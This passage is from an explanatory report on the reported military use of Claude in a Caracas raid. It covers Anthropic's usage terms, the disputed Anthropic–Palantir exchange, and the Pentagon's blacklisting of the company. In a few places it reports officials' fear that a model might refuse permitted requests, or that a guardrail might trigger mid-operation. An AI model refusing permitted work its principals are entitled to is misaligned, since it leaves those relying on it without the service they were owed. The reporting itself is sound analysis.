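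## Whether the reported use was allowed under Anthropic's terms

If the military did use Claude in the Caracas raid, it probably stayed within Anthropic's rules. The ban on facilitating violence that the Journal cited comes from Anthropic's usage policy for ordinary customers, and the military had separate terms. The full wording of those terms is not public, and whether the use complied depends partly on what officers asked Claude to do.

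### What the public policy prohibits

The public version of Anthropic's usage policy in force on the night of the raid took effect on 15 September 2025, according to *Usage policy update* (2025). The clause that most obviously fits a military raid bans users from helping with or encouraging "any act of violence or intimidation" against a person, group, animal or property. This clause is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) and in the version in force in December 2026, so it almost certainly applied during the raid.

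The 2024 policy also prohibits tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and gives "battlefield management applications" as an example. Anthropic said its 2025 revision kept the limits on surveillance and tracking. A private security firm that used Claude to follow a president's movements and plan an armed raid on his house would therefore break the public rules in at least two ways.

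The weapons clause fits the reported use less well. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* preserves the March 2026 text, which barred customers from producing, modifying or designing weapons and other "systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". That mostly covers making weapons, which is different from choosing where to drop an existing bomb. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is more explicit and prohibits developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates that version to 12 November 2026, ten months after the raid.

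Because the government described the raid as an arrest, the 2024 policy's ban on official law enforcement uses of Claude is also relevant. The ban had a few exceptions, such as summarising documents.

The Pentagon may still be allowed to do things that the public policy forbids. Anthropic can sign contracts with government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The 2024 policy already included this wording, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* shows it unchanged in spring 2026.

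### How the military's terms differ

In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". The examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. All other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons" and malicious cyber operations. Those terms might have allowed an analyst to use Claude to study Maduro's habits, but they would not have allowed a planner to use it to choose bombing targets.

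The terms then became looser. In October 2025 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that Anthropic was planning four changes for national security customers:

- They could use Claude to conduct cyber operations, with a person involved. Until then, the source said, they had used it only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats.
- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it.
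- The military could generate material such as war-gaming scenarios and training documents.
- Customers could explore possible future uses in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

Anthropic seems to have carried out at least the first of these, because the military's policy permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed such operations and two kinds of intelligence work only as examples, so the policy may have permitted other activities too.

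The contract in force during the raid evidently restricted more than lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A source told Axios in mid-February that the existing policy had additional restrictions, but nobody has published a list of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on 27 February, gives only those two exceptions to the company's support for "all lawful uses of AI for national security", but that was its position in the negotiations.

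The exact wording of the two restrictions is not public either. The court took its description from a filing in the case. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the company's California lawsuit, describes the first as a ban on lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". The complaint does not define those three words, though they could matter a great deal in practice.

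### Five tasks under the known terms

Claude's actual task is unknown, so it helps to consider several possible tasks. Claude's behaviour would not show whether any of them was allowed, because a model can answer a request that the contract forbids.

**Translating an intercept.** If an analyst gave Claude the transcript of a Venezuelan officer's phone call and asked for an English translation, that was almost certainly allowed. According to the complaint, a government addendum to the policy permits the analysis of "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information", and translation is a basic part of that work. Anthropic has not published the addendum, so it is unclear whether the translation would still be allowed if the agency collected the call unlawfully. Whether the raid itself was lawful under international law is a separate question.

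Anthropic's public usage policy would probably forbid using Claude to summarise surveillance of a compound, because it would help the military track people without their consent. The military terms allowed intelligence analysis, however, and the surveillance ban that Anthropic insisted on keeping protects Americans, whereas Maduro and Flores are Venezuelan. A report on the guards' routine, written weeks before the raid, therefore looks permissible. A running summary of a drone's video feed during the assault is harder to classify, since it begins to resemble battlefield management. Nothing public shows whether the military terms kept the prohibitions on battlefield management and law enforcement.

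**Comparing assault plans.** A planner might give Claude two landing plans and ask which would suffer more if one helicopter arrived late. Amodei listed "operational planning" among the military's existing uses of Claude in the statement Anthropic (2026) published on 26 February. The complaint also mentions "supporting military operations", which is broad enough to include a raid. But Michael told Pirate Wires that the AI contracts he inherited in August 2025 prohibited planning kinetic strikes. Anthropic may have relaxed its terms after that, or the terms may have treated planning a raid differently from planning an airstrike. This use was probably allowed, though the evidence is weaker than for translation.

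Proposing bombing targets for officers to approve is the most uncertain case. If an officer examines each target and can reject it, a person has made the decision to attack, so the ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not seem to apply. But an officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes has barely examined them, and no published definition of "human oversight" specifies whether that counts.

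Other terms might also have prohibited it. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions left the restriction on using weapons in place, and the California court did not say whether the company had removed it by January 2026. Michael's remark about kinetic strikes suggests that such a limit existed at least until the previous summer. However, the planned permission for Claude to make recommendations from foreign intelligence suggests the use may have been allowed, because a list of targets could be a recommendation. If someone did use Claude like this in Caracas, the public evidence would not show whether that use broke the contract.

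Every known version of the military terms prohibited using Claude to steer an armed drone that picks its own targets and attacks without a human decision. According to the complaint, Anthropic had neither trained nor tested Claude for this use. It is less clear whether the prohibition covered an unarmed drone that chooses which vehicle to film, since that drone is not lethal. An officer might also argue that sending an armed drone into a small area with orders to attack anything there amounts to human oversight, though Anthropic would presumably reject that argument.

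The known terms most clearly permit the tasks that language models do most readily. If Claude was used in the raid for ordinary document work, as its earlier military uses suggest, that use probably did not breach the terms.

### Why neither side alleges a breach

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has said the military broke the terms. The source who spoke to Axios in February said Anthropic was confident the military had complied in every case. Amodei wrote two weeks later that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

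Michael went further in his memorandum of 2 March, writing that the use Anthropic's leaders had questioned was "clearly permitted" under the company's existing contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor. He did not name the operation, but he probably meant the raid.

Both sides had reasons to take this position. Michael was accusing Anthropic of hostility, and the accusation is much stronger if the company had questioned a use its contract allowed. If the contract had forbidden the use, Anthropic would only have been asking about its rights. Anthropic wanted to keep its military business, was in a difficult negotiation and could not see for itself how the military used Claude.

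Their agreement on this point is still some evidence that the use was allowed. Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over nearly everything else, in the press and in two courts, and both had access to the contract. A breach would also have helped Anthropic explain why one of its executives had raised the subject, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

If the use broke Anthropic's terms, it is also unclear who would have been in breach. The California court said the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the policy, and Michael referred to a contract with the prime contractor. If the Journal is right that Claude was used in the raid through Palantir, Anthropic would presumably have taken any complaint to Palantir first.

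### The critics' objection

Some critics think compliance with these terms offers little reassurance. The court called the military policy "a purely contractual limit", so Anthropic depends on the customer, or a contractor the customer pays, to report a violation. Either might report one, but both would have obvious reasons not to.

Anthropic emphasised in its complaint that the policy gives it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" government operations, which was a good answer to the Pentagon's claim that the company wanted a veto over military decisions. Anthropic made a similar point in early March, when it wrote that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". But having little power to interfere also limits what Anthropic can do if the military ignores the terms.

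Other critics think the terms cover too little. In March 2026 four organisations filed a brief in the California case, supporting neither side. They argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). They have in mind cases such as an officer hurriedly approving a list of targets. The restriction may not apply because a person is formally in charge, but a mistake by the model could still kill someone.

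A few days after the Journal's story, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked what happens to companies that try to enforce "their own self-imposed guardrails", and warned that punishing Anthropic would teach the rest of the industry that responsibility is a liability. On this view, even a well-written limit works only while the company can withstand the consequences of enforcing it.

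The critics probably understate what a contract can do. Michael spent months trying to remove Anthropic's restrictions and complained at length about what they stopped him from doing. He would have had little reason to do this if officials ignored them. Large contractors also have lawyers who read the terms, and a supplier that discovers a violation can refuse to renew. There is less evidence that the two restrictions that caused the dispute had any effect. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, they had not affected "a single government mission". Either the military had not yet wanted to do those things with Claude, or it had and Anthropic did not know.

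The part of the objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Some details of military contracts have to stay secret, but Anthropic showed in 2024 that it could describe its exceptions in general terms without harming operations. Outsiders learned of the later changes mostly from an unnamed source and the litigation. The clearest public description of what the military could do with Claude in January 2026 is a short passage in a court order that came out almost eight months after the raid.

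## What an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, and what each side says about it

According to US officials, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive after the raid whether the military had used Claude in it. Palantir told the Pentagon about the question, and officials there took it as a sign that Anthropic might fail them in a later operation. Anthropic says it expressed no concerns and discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The published accounts do not name the executives and all seem to come from people who were not in the conversation.

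### The first complaint and the first denial

A senior administration official gave the earliest account, to Axios on 13 February. The official said that Anthropic had asked about the raid and that the question suggested it might not approve, but did not say whom the company had asked or how the official knew. The official added that the Pentagon had to reconsider its partnership with any company that "would jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters in the field". Since the raid was already over, the official was presumably worried about future raids.

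Anthropic's denial changed while the story was developing. In what appears to be an earlier version of the Axios story, preserved on the Effective Altruism Forum, a spokesperson said only that Anthropic "didn't make any such call to the Department of War". That statement could be true even if someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir.

The later version has a fuller answer from the spokesperson, who said Anthropic had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with "any industry partners, including Palantir, outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Anthropic has kept to this wording, and Fortune (2026) was still quoting it on 13 March. The denial does not rule out a routine, technical conversation between Anthropic and Palantir about the raid.

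### How the story reached the Pentagon

Two days later, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the senior official said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had played a part in the raid. The executive raised the question "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", the official said, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot".

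The Anthropic executive may have mentioned the shooting, or the official may have been giving their own explanation of why a company like Anthropic would object. The word "obviously" makes the second reading more likely. Axios also now reported as fact that the military had used Claude through Palantir, which it had been unable to establish on 13 February, but it did not explain how it had found out.

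A Pentagon official told Fox News much the same and added that the Palantir executive had reported the exchange "because he was alarmed". The official also said the question "was raised in such a way to imply" disapproval. The wording is so close to what Axios published that both outlets may have spoken to the same person, or to two people who had agreed on what to say, so the two reports can't be treated as independent confirmation.

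*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), published on 17 February, gave the most detailed description of the setting. Albergotti wrote that the conversation took place soon after the raid, during a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive "gathered from the exchange" that Anthropic disapproved of the military using its technology for that purpose. A senior Defense Department official said the executive then reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

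Anthropic's spokesman called this account "false." He said the company had not discussed the matter with partners outside technical conversations or "expressed concerns to" them.

According to SAN, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed Claude. The exchange does not appear in the Journal's first story as To Vima carried it. The officials' version is slightly different. In it, the question was whether the military had used Claude, which someone might ask without knowing that it had. Asking how assumes that it had, and the answer would be more useful to an engineer.

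### From a question to "concern"

A Washington Post story of 22 February, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026), gave two versions of the exchange. In one, a senior defence official said the Anthropic executive had asked whether the company's tools played a part in the raid. The official said the Palantir executive relayed the question to the Pentagon and said it implied that Anthropic might have disapproved. In this version, the interpretation came from Palantir and the Pentagon accepted it.

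Another administration official told the Post that Anthropic had "expressed concern over the Maduro raid". This claim is much stronger than those of earlier officials, who had all described a question and an implication. The official did not say how Anthropic had expressed its concern or to whom. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had made the same stronger claim three days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) was more careful, reporting that the Pentagon had heard the company "had questions".

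A person familiar with the raid also told the Post that the military had used Palantir's technology and Claude to prepare for it. If that is right, a truthful answer to the Anthropic executive's question would have been yes. None of the accounts include the Palantir executive's answer.

Defense Secretary Hegseth raised the complaint with Amodei in person at the Pentagon on 24 February. He specifically mentioned the claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei denied it, saying the company had not broached the topic with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations. The spokesperson's denial included the same exception.

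Amodei's denial is more useful than a press statement because he answered the charge directly and under his own name. But nobody has suggested that he was the executive who spoke to Palantir, so he was presumably relying on what his staff had told him, just as Hegseth was relying on Michael and Palantir. Two days later, Amodei said in a public statement that the company had never tried to restrict the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

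By then Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the subject of their dispute. Anthropic's spokesperson said the talks concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and had nothing to do with current operations. Pentagon officials told Fox News that those restrictions were not at the centre of the dispute. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the country needed partners who were "willing to help our warfighters in any fight". This was a demand for loyalty that new contract language could not easily have satisfied.

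### Michael's account

On 6 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, described the exchange on All-In, a technology podcast whose regular hosts include Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Michael called the exchange "the trigger point" after months of frustrating talks. He said an Anthropic executive "called Palantir" and asked "was our software used in that raid". He added that the answer was classified and that the executive was implying such a use might violate Anthropic's terms of service.

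A host then suggested that Anthropic had gone behind Michael's back to collect information and perhaps withdraw the Pentagon's licence. Michael disagreed, saying, "I don't want to accuse them of that." He evidently saw nothing improper in the two companies talking, since Palantir was the prime contractor and Anthropic its subcontractor. He said the question had alarmed Palantir enough "to tell me".

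Michael is therefore the closest named source to the conversation, but he heard about it from Palantir. His account is good evidence of what Palantir told the Pentagon and how he reacted, but weaker evidence of what the Anthropic executive said, and weaker still of what the executive meant.

He said he wondered what would happen if the software failed in the next fight, or if "some guardrail kicked up, some refusal happened", and left American troops at risk. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on a single supplier. The next day, Ma (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, that Anthropic called the inquiry routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access.

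Michael recounted the dispute again on Ruthless, a political podcast. On 31 August, the military blogger CDR Salamander published part of the transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. In that passage, Michael mentions neither Palantir nor the raid. The turning point in this account is the alleged reply about an incoming missile, in which Anthropic's side told him to call. On All-In, he had described that reply as "another holy cow moment".

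Both grievances amount to a fear that a supplier might hesitate or need persuading at the worst possible time. Michael's retellings also differ slightly, which is a reason not to rely on his exact words. He said on All-In that the military had 90 seconds to deal with the missile, and on Ruthless that it had two minutes. Most people's stories vary that much, but he was in the room for the missile conversation, and his wording is likely to be less reliable for Anthropic's exchange with Palantir, where he was not present.

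### What officials and staff put in writing

Michael mentioned the exchange in one sentence of his memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He listed this last in a series of complaints and wrote that it made Anthropic's "hostile posture" worse.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael explained in his declaration of 17 March that the questioning he had attributed to Anthropic's "leadership" was a single comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to an unnamed software vendor.

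A sworn declaration carries more weight than an anonymous quotation because the person who signs it can face penalties for lying. But Michael was almost certainly describing the same episode as on the podcast, and if so, his knowledge of it was second-hand, from Palantir.

The court found nothing in the government's file to show what had worried the executive. It could have been Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop this use of Claude. A government lawyer nevertheless argued in court that "questioning" and "raising concerns" were signs that the company was subversive. The judge rejected this argument.

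Anthropic's sworn evidence comes mainly from Sarah Heck, its head of policy. In a passage quoted by the website AIChief, she swore that no Anthropic employee told the Pentagon during the negotiations that the company wanted to approve military operations. She also said that the Pentagon never raised in those talks its fear that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation, and that this fear first appeared in the government's court papers.

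Those statements concern the negotiations with the Pentagon, so they do not contradict Michael's account of a conversation between two companies. They are harder to reconcile with his description of shock throughout the leadership. If officials had been so afraid that Claude would fail in the next fight, somebody would probably have asked Anthropic whether that could happen. Hegseth did bring up Palantir on 24 February but, by Heck's undisputed account, said nothing at that meeting about the models being unsafe or insecure.

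Anthropic's most important evidence is an assurance from Amodei. Before the government acted against the company on 27 February, he told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. The California court treated this as undisputed, citing a paragraph of Heck's declaration that directly follows her account of the 24 February meeting. Amodei may therefore have given the assurance at that meeting, with Hegseth and Michael present.

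The assurance shows the company's position by late February, but not what the executive had said weeks earlier. The executive may have had doubts that Amodei did not share, or Amodei may have been trying to calm a customer who was threatening to ruin him.

Michael's phrase about "active military operations" must refer to an operation before the war in Iran, most likely the one in Caracas. The United States was already at war in Iran when he wrote the memorandum, but that war began only after the government had acted against Anthropic, and Amodei's assurance came earlier still.

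### Which accounts can be true together

Most of what the two sides say can be true at once. Suppose the companies held their regular check-in a week or two after the raid, when it was still in the news, and the Anthropic executive asked whether Claude had been used in the raid or how it had performed. The Palantir executive, knowing that Anthropic restricts what customers may do with Claude, might have heard the question as a warning. Palantir might then have told Michael, who told Hegseth. In that case, officials could have honestly repeated what they had heard, and Anthropic could honestly say it had expressed no concerns.

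Palantir had reasons to hear Anthropic's question as a warning. According to Albergotti, Anthropic had previously turned down requests from contractors that worked with federal law enforcement, because it would not make an exception for certain tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Palantir, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. It also had to answer for the finished product to the Pentagon, its most important kind of customer, and would have had to explain the problem if Anthropic had objected. Albergotti wrote that military planners worried they might rely on a company like Palantir and then discover during an operation that they could not use its software.

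The phrase "strictly technical" is the hardest part of Anthropic's denial to reconcile with Michael's account. A question about how well Claude had handled the volume of requests that night would be technical, but it is a stretch to describe "was our software used in that raid" that way. If Michael has the question right, the denial depends on a generous definition of "technical". Perhaps the executive did ask about performance, and that part was left out of the version that reached the Pentagon.

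The accounts also conflict on a smaller point, the setting of the conversation. Michael said that the executive "called" Palantir, and the official who spoke to Axios implied that Anthropic had sought the conversation out. Albergotti placed it in a regular meeting. Such a meeting can take place by phone, so both versions may be right. Albergotti's deserves some extra weight because it makes the executive's question look more innocent, even though much of his article relies on a Pentagon official who was complaining about that question.

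The claim that Anthropic "expressed concern" cannot be true if Anthropic's denial is true. It is also the least well supported of the government's claims, because the officials who described the conversation in more detail said only that the question implied possible disapproval. The speaker probably oversimplified the conversation when summarizing it.

Michael's remark about the terms of service is doubtful for a similar reason. None of the officials quoted in February said the executive had hinted at a violation, and a source had told Axios on 13 February that Anthropic was confident the military had complied. Michael had written four days before the podcast that the contract clearly permitted the use. He may have thought the executive was hinting, wrongly, at a violation. It seems at least as likely that he added the hint himself, because he had spent months arguing over the terms.

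The timing is uncertain too. Albergotti wrote that the conversation took place soon after the raid, which would normally mean January. In his memorandum, Michael places it after his complaint about hostile press coverage in "the final weeks of negotiations", though he may not have been listing events in order. If the exchange happened in early or mid-January, he knew about it for weeks while he kept seeking a deal with Anthropic. This would suggest that the question worried him but did not rule out a deal.

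Many officials have described the exchange, but their knowledge appears to come, through the Pentagon, from a single Palantir executive, whom none of these accounts quotes. If so, the number of officials repeating the story does not make it better established. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, wrote on 27 February that the dispute rested partly on "games of telephone", which describes the Palantir episode well.

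The two executives probably discussed the raid. Hegseth raised the matter with Amodei, Michael said under oath that an executive had made a comment, and Anthropic worded its denial carefully enough to allow for a conversation. The evidence that anyone at Anthropic voiced disapproval is much weaker. No published account goes beyond Michael's second-hand paraphrase of what the executive said, and neither side has produced an email or a note of the meeting.

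The missing words matter because the court's possible explanations have very different implications. If the executive worried that Claude might mistranslate a message during a raid, Anthropic was doing what the maker of any unreliable tool should do. A legal worry could have been about Anthropic's own contract or about the raid itself, which many Democrats condemned as lawless. The Pentagon would have had most to fear from a moral objection to the killing, because neither a better model nor a lawyer's opinion that the raid was legal would remove it.

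### Should a supplier ask?

Anthropic had a good reason to ask what had happened, and no other way to find out. Its spokesperson had also said that the company worked closely with its partners to ensure that customers followed its policies, a promise that would mean little if nobody at Anthropic were allowed to ask a partner such questions.

Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, thinks the question was natural. In *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, Rinehart (2026) points out that Trump and General Caine had themselves described the operation in public in some detail, so anyone at Anthropic who was paying attention "would have had good reason to ask" whether and how its technology was involved. He also considers the Pentagon's underlying concerns legitimate.

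There is also a practical argument for asking. When a model makes a mistake on a classified network, only its developer can train a better one, and the developer needs to know what went wrong. Albergotti, who thinks Anthropic has been too eager to control its customers, compares an AI company to the maker of a fighter jet. He writes that the manufacturer may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it does not demand a promise that no pilot will ever exceed it. That is a fair criticism of the two restrictions but a weak argument against asking, because a manufacturer would want to know what happened when a pilot did exceed the limit.

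A commander planning a raid, however, cannot easily tell whether such a question from a supplier is curiosity or the first sign of a problem. Claude might refuse a request because of its training, or Anthropic might decline to supply the next version, and the military had no replacement ready.

CDR Salamander dealt with this difficulty in Afghanistan, where he worked at the Kabul headquarters of ISAF, the NATO-led force. Each country that sent troops could attach "national caveats", limits on what its soldiers could do, and part of his job was to plan around them. He says that in one district only 100 of the 2,500 soldiers could take part in combat, because the other countries did not let theirs leave the base. He thinks the Pentagon was right to keep Anthropic out of national defence, and he compares the company's position to the maker of the B-2 bomber demanding a vote on how the air force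 flies it.

His example also shows why an unexpected question might be more alarming than a written restriction. A planner who knows in advance that 2,400 soldiers must stay on base can send others, but he can do little about a restriction he discovers when the helicopters are already in the air. If the Anthropic executive did hint that the raid might have broken the rules, officials may have wondered what other limits the company had in mind.

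Albergotti cites a precedent for such fears. Elon Musk reportedly cut off access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude on a classified network, but Michael may not have known that. When an All-In host asked whether Anthropic's employees could interfere with the model, Michael said they could change it.

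Frank Kendall, who was secretary of the air force under President Biden, also doubts that suppliers can reasonably set limits on such a fast-changing technology. He told the Post, in the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that anything a company gives the Defense Department is "likely going to be used to help kill people". He said a company that fears the administration will act unlawfully should not work with it at all.

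The timing of the executive's question matters because asking about an operation while it is under way distracts people who have no time to answer, and may spread secret information when a leak would do the most harm. The detailed accounts, from Michael, Albergotti and the Post's official, all place the conversation after the raid. Michael's memorandum says that military operations were going on at the time, but not which ones. He could have meant the US attacks on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean, which continued after Maduro's capture.

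The executive's question seems reasonable, given that it came after the raid and went through the prime contractor, even if the answer had to be that Anthropic was not entitled to know. The executive could have avoided some of the trouble by explaining why the company was asking, though the Pentagon could have avoided more of it by promptly asking Anthropic to explain. In the published accounts, Hegseth was the first official to raise the exchange directly with Amodei, more than seven weeks after the raid.

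Michael's fear of depending on one supplier was well founded whatever the executive meant. A model can refuse a request or fail under pressure even if everyone at the company that made it supports the operation. The obvious remedy was a second supplier, and Michael told All-In that he had called Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to ask for help in case the talks with Anthropic failed. He said he wanted several companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Albergotti also thought the Pentagon was entitled to look elsewhere, but he called its threats against Anthropic "unusual and out of proportion with the challenge" ten days before the government carried out the first of them.

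## From the report to the blacklisting, 14 February to 6 March 2026

Within three days of the Journal's story, the Pentagon went from talking about re-evaluating its partnership with Anthropic to threatening the company. On 16 February a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and declaring it a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems and that the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle," the official said, adding that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Parnell, the chief spokesman, confirmed on the record that the relationship was under review.

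The label could cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million, compared with annual revenue of about $14 billion. According to Axios, companies doing business with the military would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest American companies were using it.

The Pentagon also had a lot to lose, since no other model was yet running on its classified networks. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defence official told Axios shortly before Hegseth met Amodei.

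### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on a Tuesday morning. Hegseth brought his deputy Steve Feinberg, Michael, Parnell, the department's top lawyer and its head of acquisition. The meeting lasted less than an hour, according to *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times reconstruction by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based on interviews with a dozen people. A senior defence official told Axios the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", though another source called it cordial.

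The best account of what Hegseth said comes from Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose sworn description the government did not dispute. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors to choose from, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*, he also said that when the government buys planes from Boeing, the company has no say in how the Pentagon uses them. He raised the exchange with Palantir too.

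Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two restrictions.

That law lets the president compel private companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim this time was to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. It was unclear whether the law allowed this. A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the law covers products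 a company already sells commercially, and that Claude Gov was custom-built software.

The two threats conflict, because the supply chain label would treat Claude as too dangerous to keep using, while the Defense Production Act would treat it as something the military needs. Hegseth's position is partly defensible, since a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and a military with only one supplier should worry about that. But Anthropic's influence over a military model comes from training it before the handover, so if officials really feared sabotage, using the act would have meant ordering the suspected saboteurs to train the next version.

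Some officials seem to have noticed the difficulty. After Amodei left, they discussed using the act, but they were not sure that the government could trust Anthropic. Two sources told CBS News that this doubt might lead them to choose the label instead. The Pentagon later dropped the idea of using the act.

### Amodei's refusal

Parnell repeated the demand on X on Thursday 26 February, calling it "a simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from endangering military operations. Amodei published his answer that evening, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

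Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", but he did not rule out fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The department had not accepted the offer. On surveillance, he repeated his point that the government can buy commercial records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He also renewed his offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

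Michael responded on X that night, accusing Amodei of lying and of having a "God-complex". According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Amodei's statement infuriated defence officials, who thought he was playing to Anthropic's own staff, some of whom were upset about the Venezuela revelations, and to engineers at rival companies, who might press their employers to take the same position. The officials felt Amodei could have walked away quietly. That was perhaps an unrealistic expectation, because Hegseth had threatened Anthropic two days earlier with a label that no American firm had ever publicly received.

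### The last day

On the morning of Friday 27 February, Trump told Hegseth that he had written a post attacking Anthropic and ordering agencies to stop working with it. The negotiators kept talking. People on both sides told Frenkel and colleagues that the only remaining disagreement was over a few words about surveillance. Officials at intelligence agencies, including the CIA, had privately urged both sides to make a deal.

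Those few words covered a large part of the original disagreement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude to collect and analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs electronic spying for foreign intelligence. But it wanted a legally binding promise from the Pentagon not to use Claude on the unclassified commercial data. Amodei had publicly described this use of commercial data the evening before.

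Trump published his post at 3:47 p.m., while Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives. He wrote that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", although the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

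The call continued. Michael asked for Amodei, who was not on it, and learned that he was meeting his executive team and needed more time. The deadline passed, and at 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The missed conversation probably made little difference, because Trump had prepared his order that morning and issued it more than an hour before the deadline. A deal at 5 p.m. would have required him to reverse himself in public.

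Hegseth also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have gone far beyond keeping Claude out of weapons and military networks. Axios pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it depends on. Yet Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

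Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban. It said a designation could restrict the use of Claude only in work on Pentagon contracts, and it promised to challenge any designation in court.

Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the legal questions were settled. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that Friday, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. An instruction at the State Department was "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days the Treasury dropped Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to it, and the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran within hours of Hegseth's announcement.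 Duffy, a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that they did so with the help of Anthropic's tools.

### OpenAI's deal

Michael and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began discussing an alternative agreement on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum, and had a rough framework within a day. Altman also told the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, because it would chill the department's relations with the technology industry, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He said that OpenAI, like Anthropic, did not want the Pentagon to use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons. Altman and Michael were still settling the details by phone at 10 p.m. on 27 February, and Altman announced the agreement that night.

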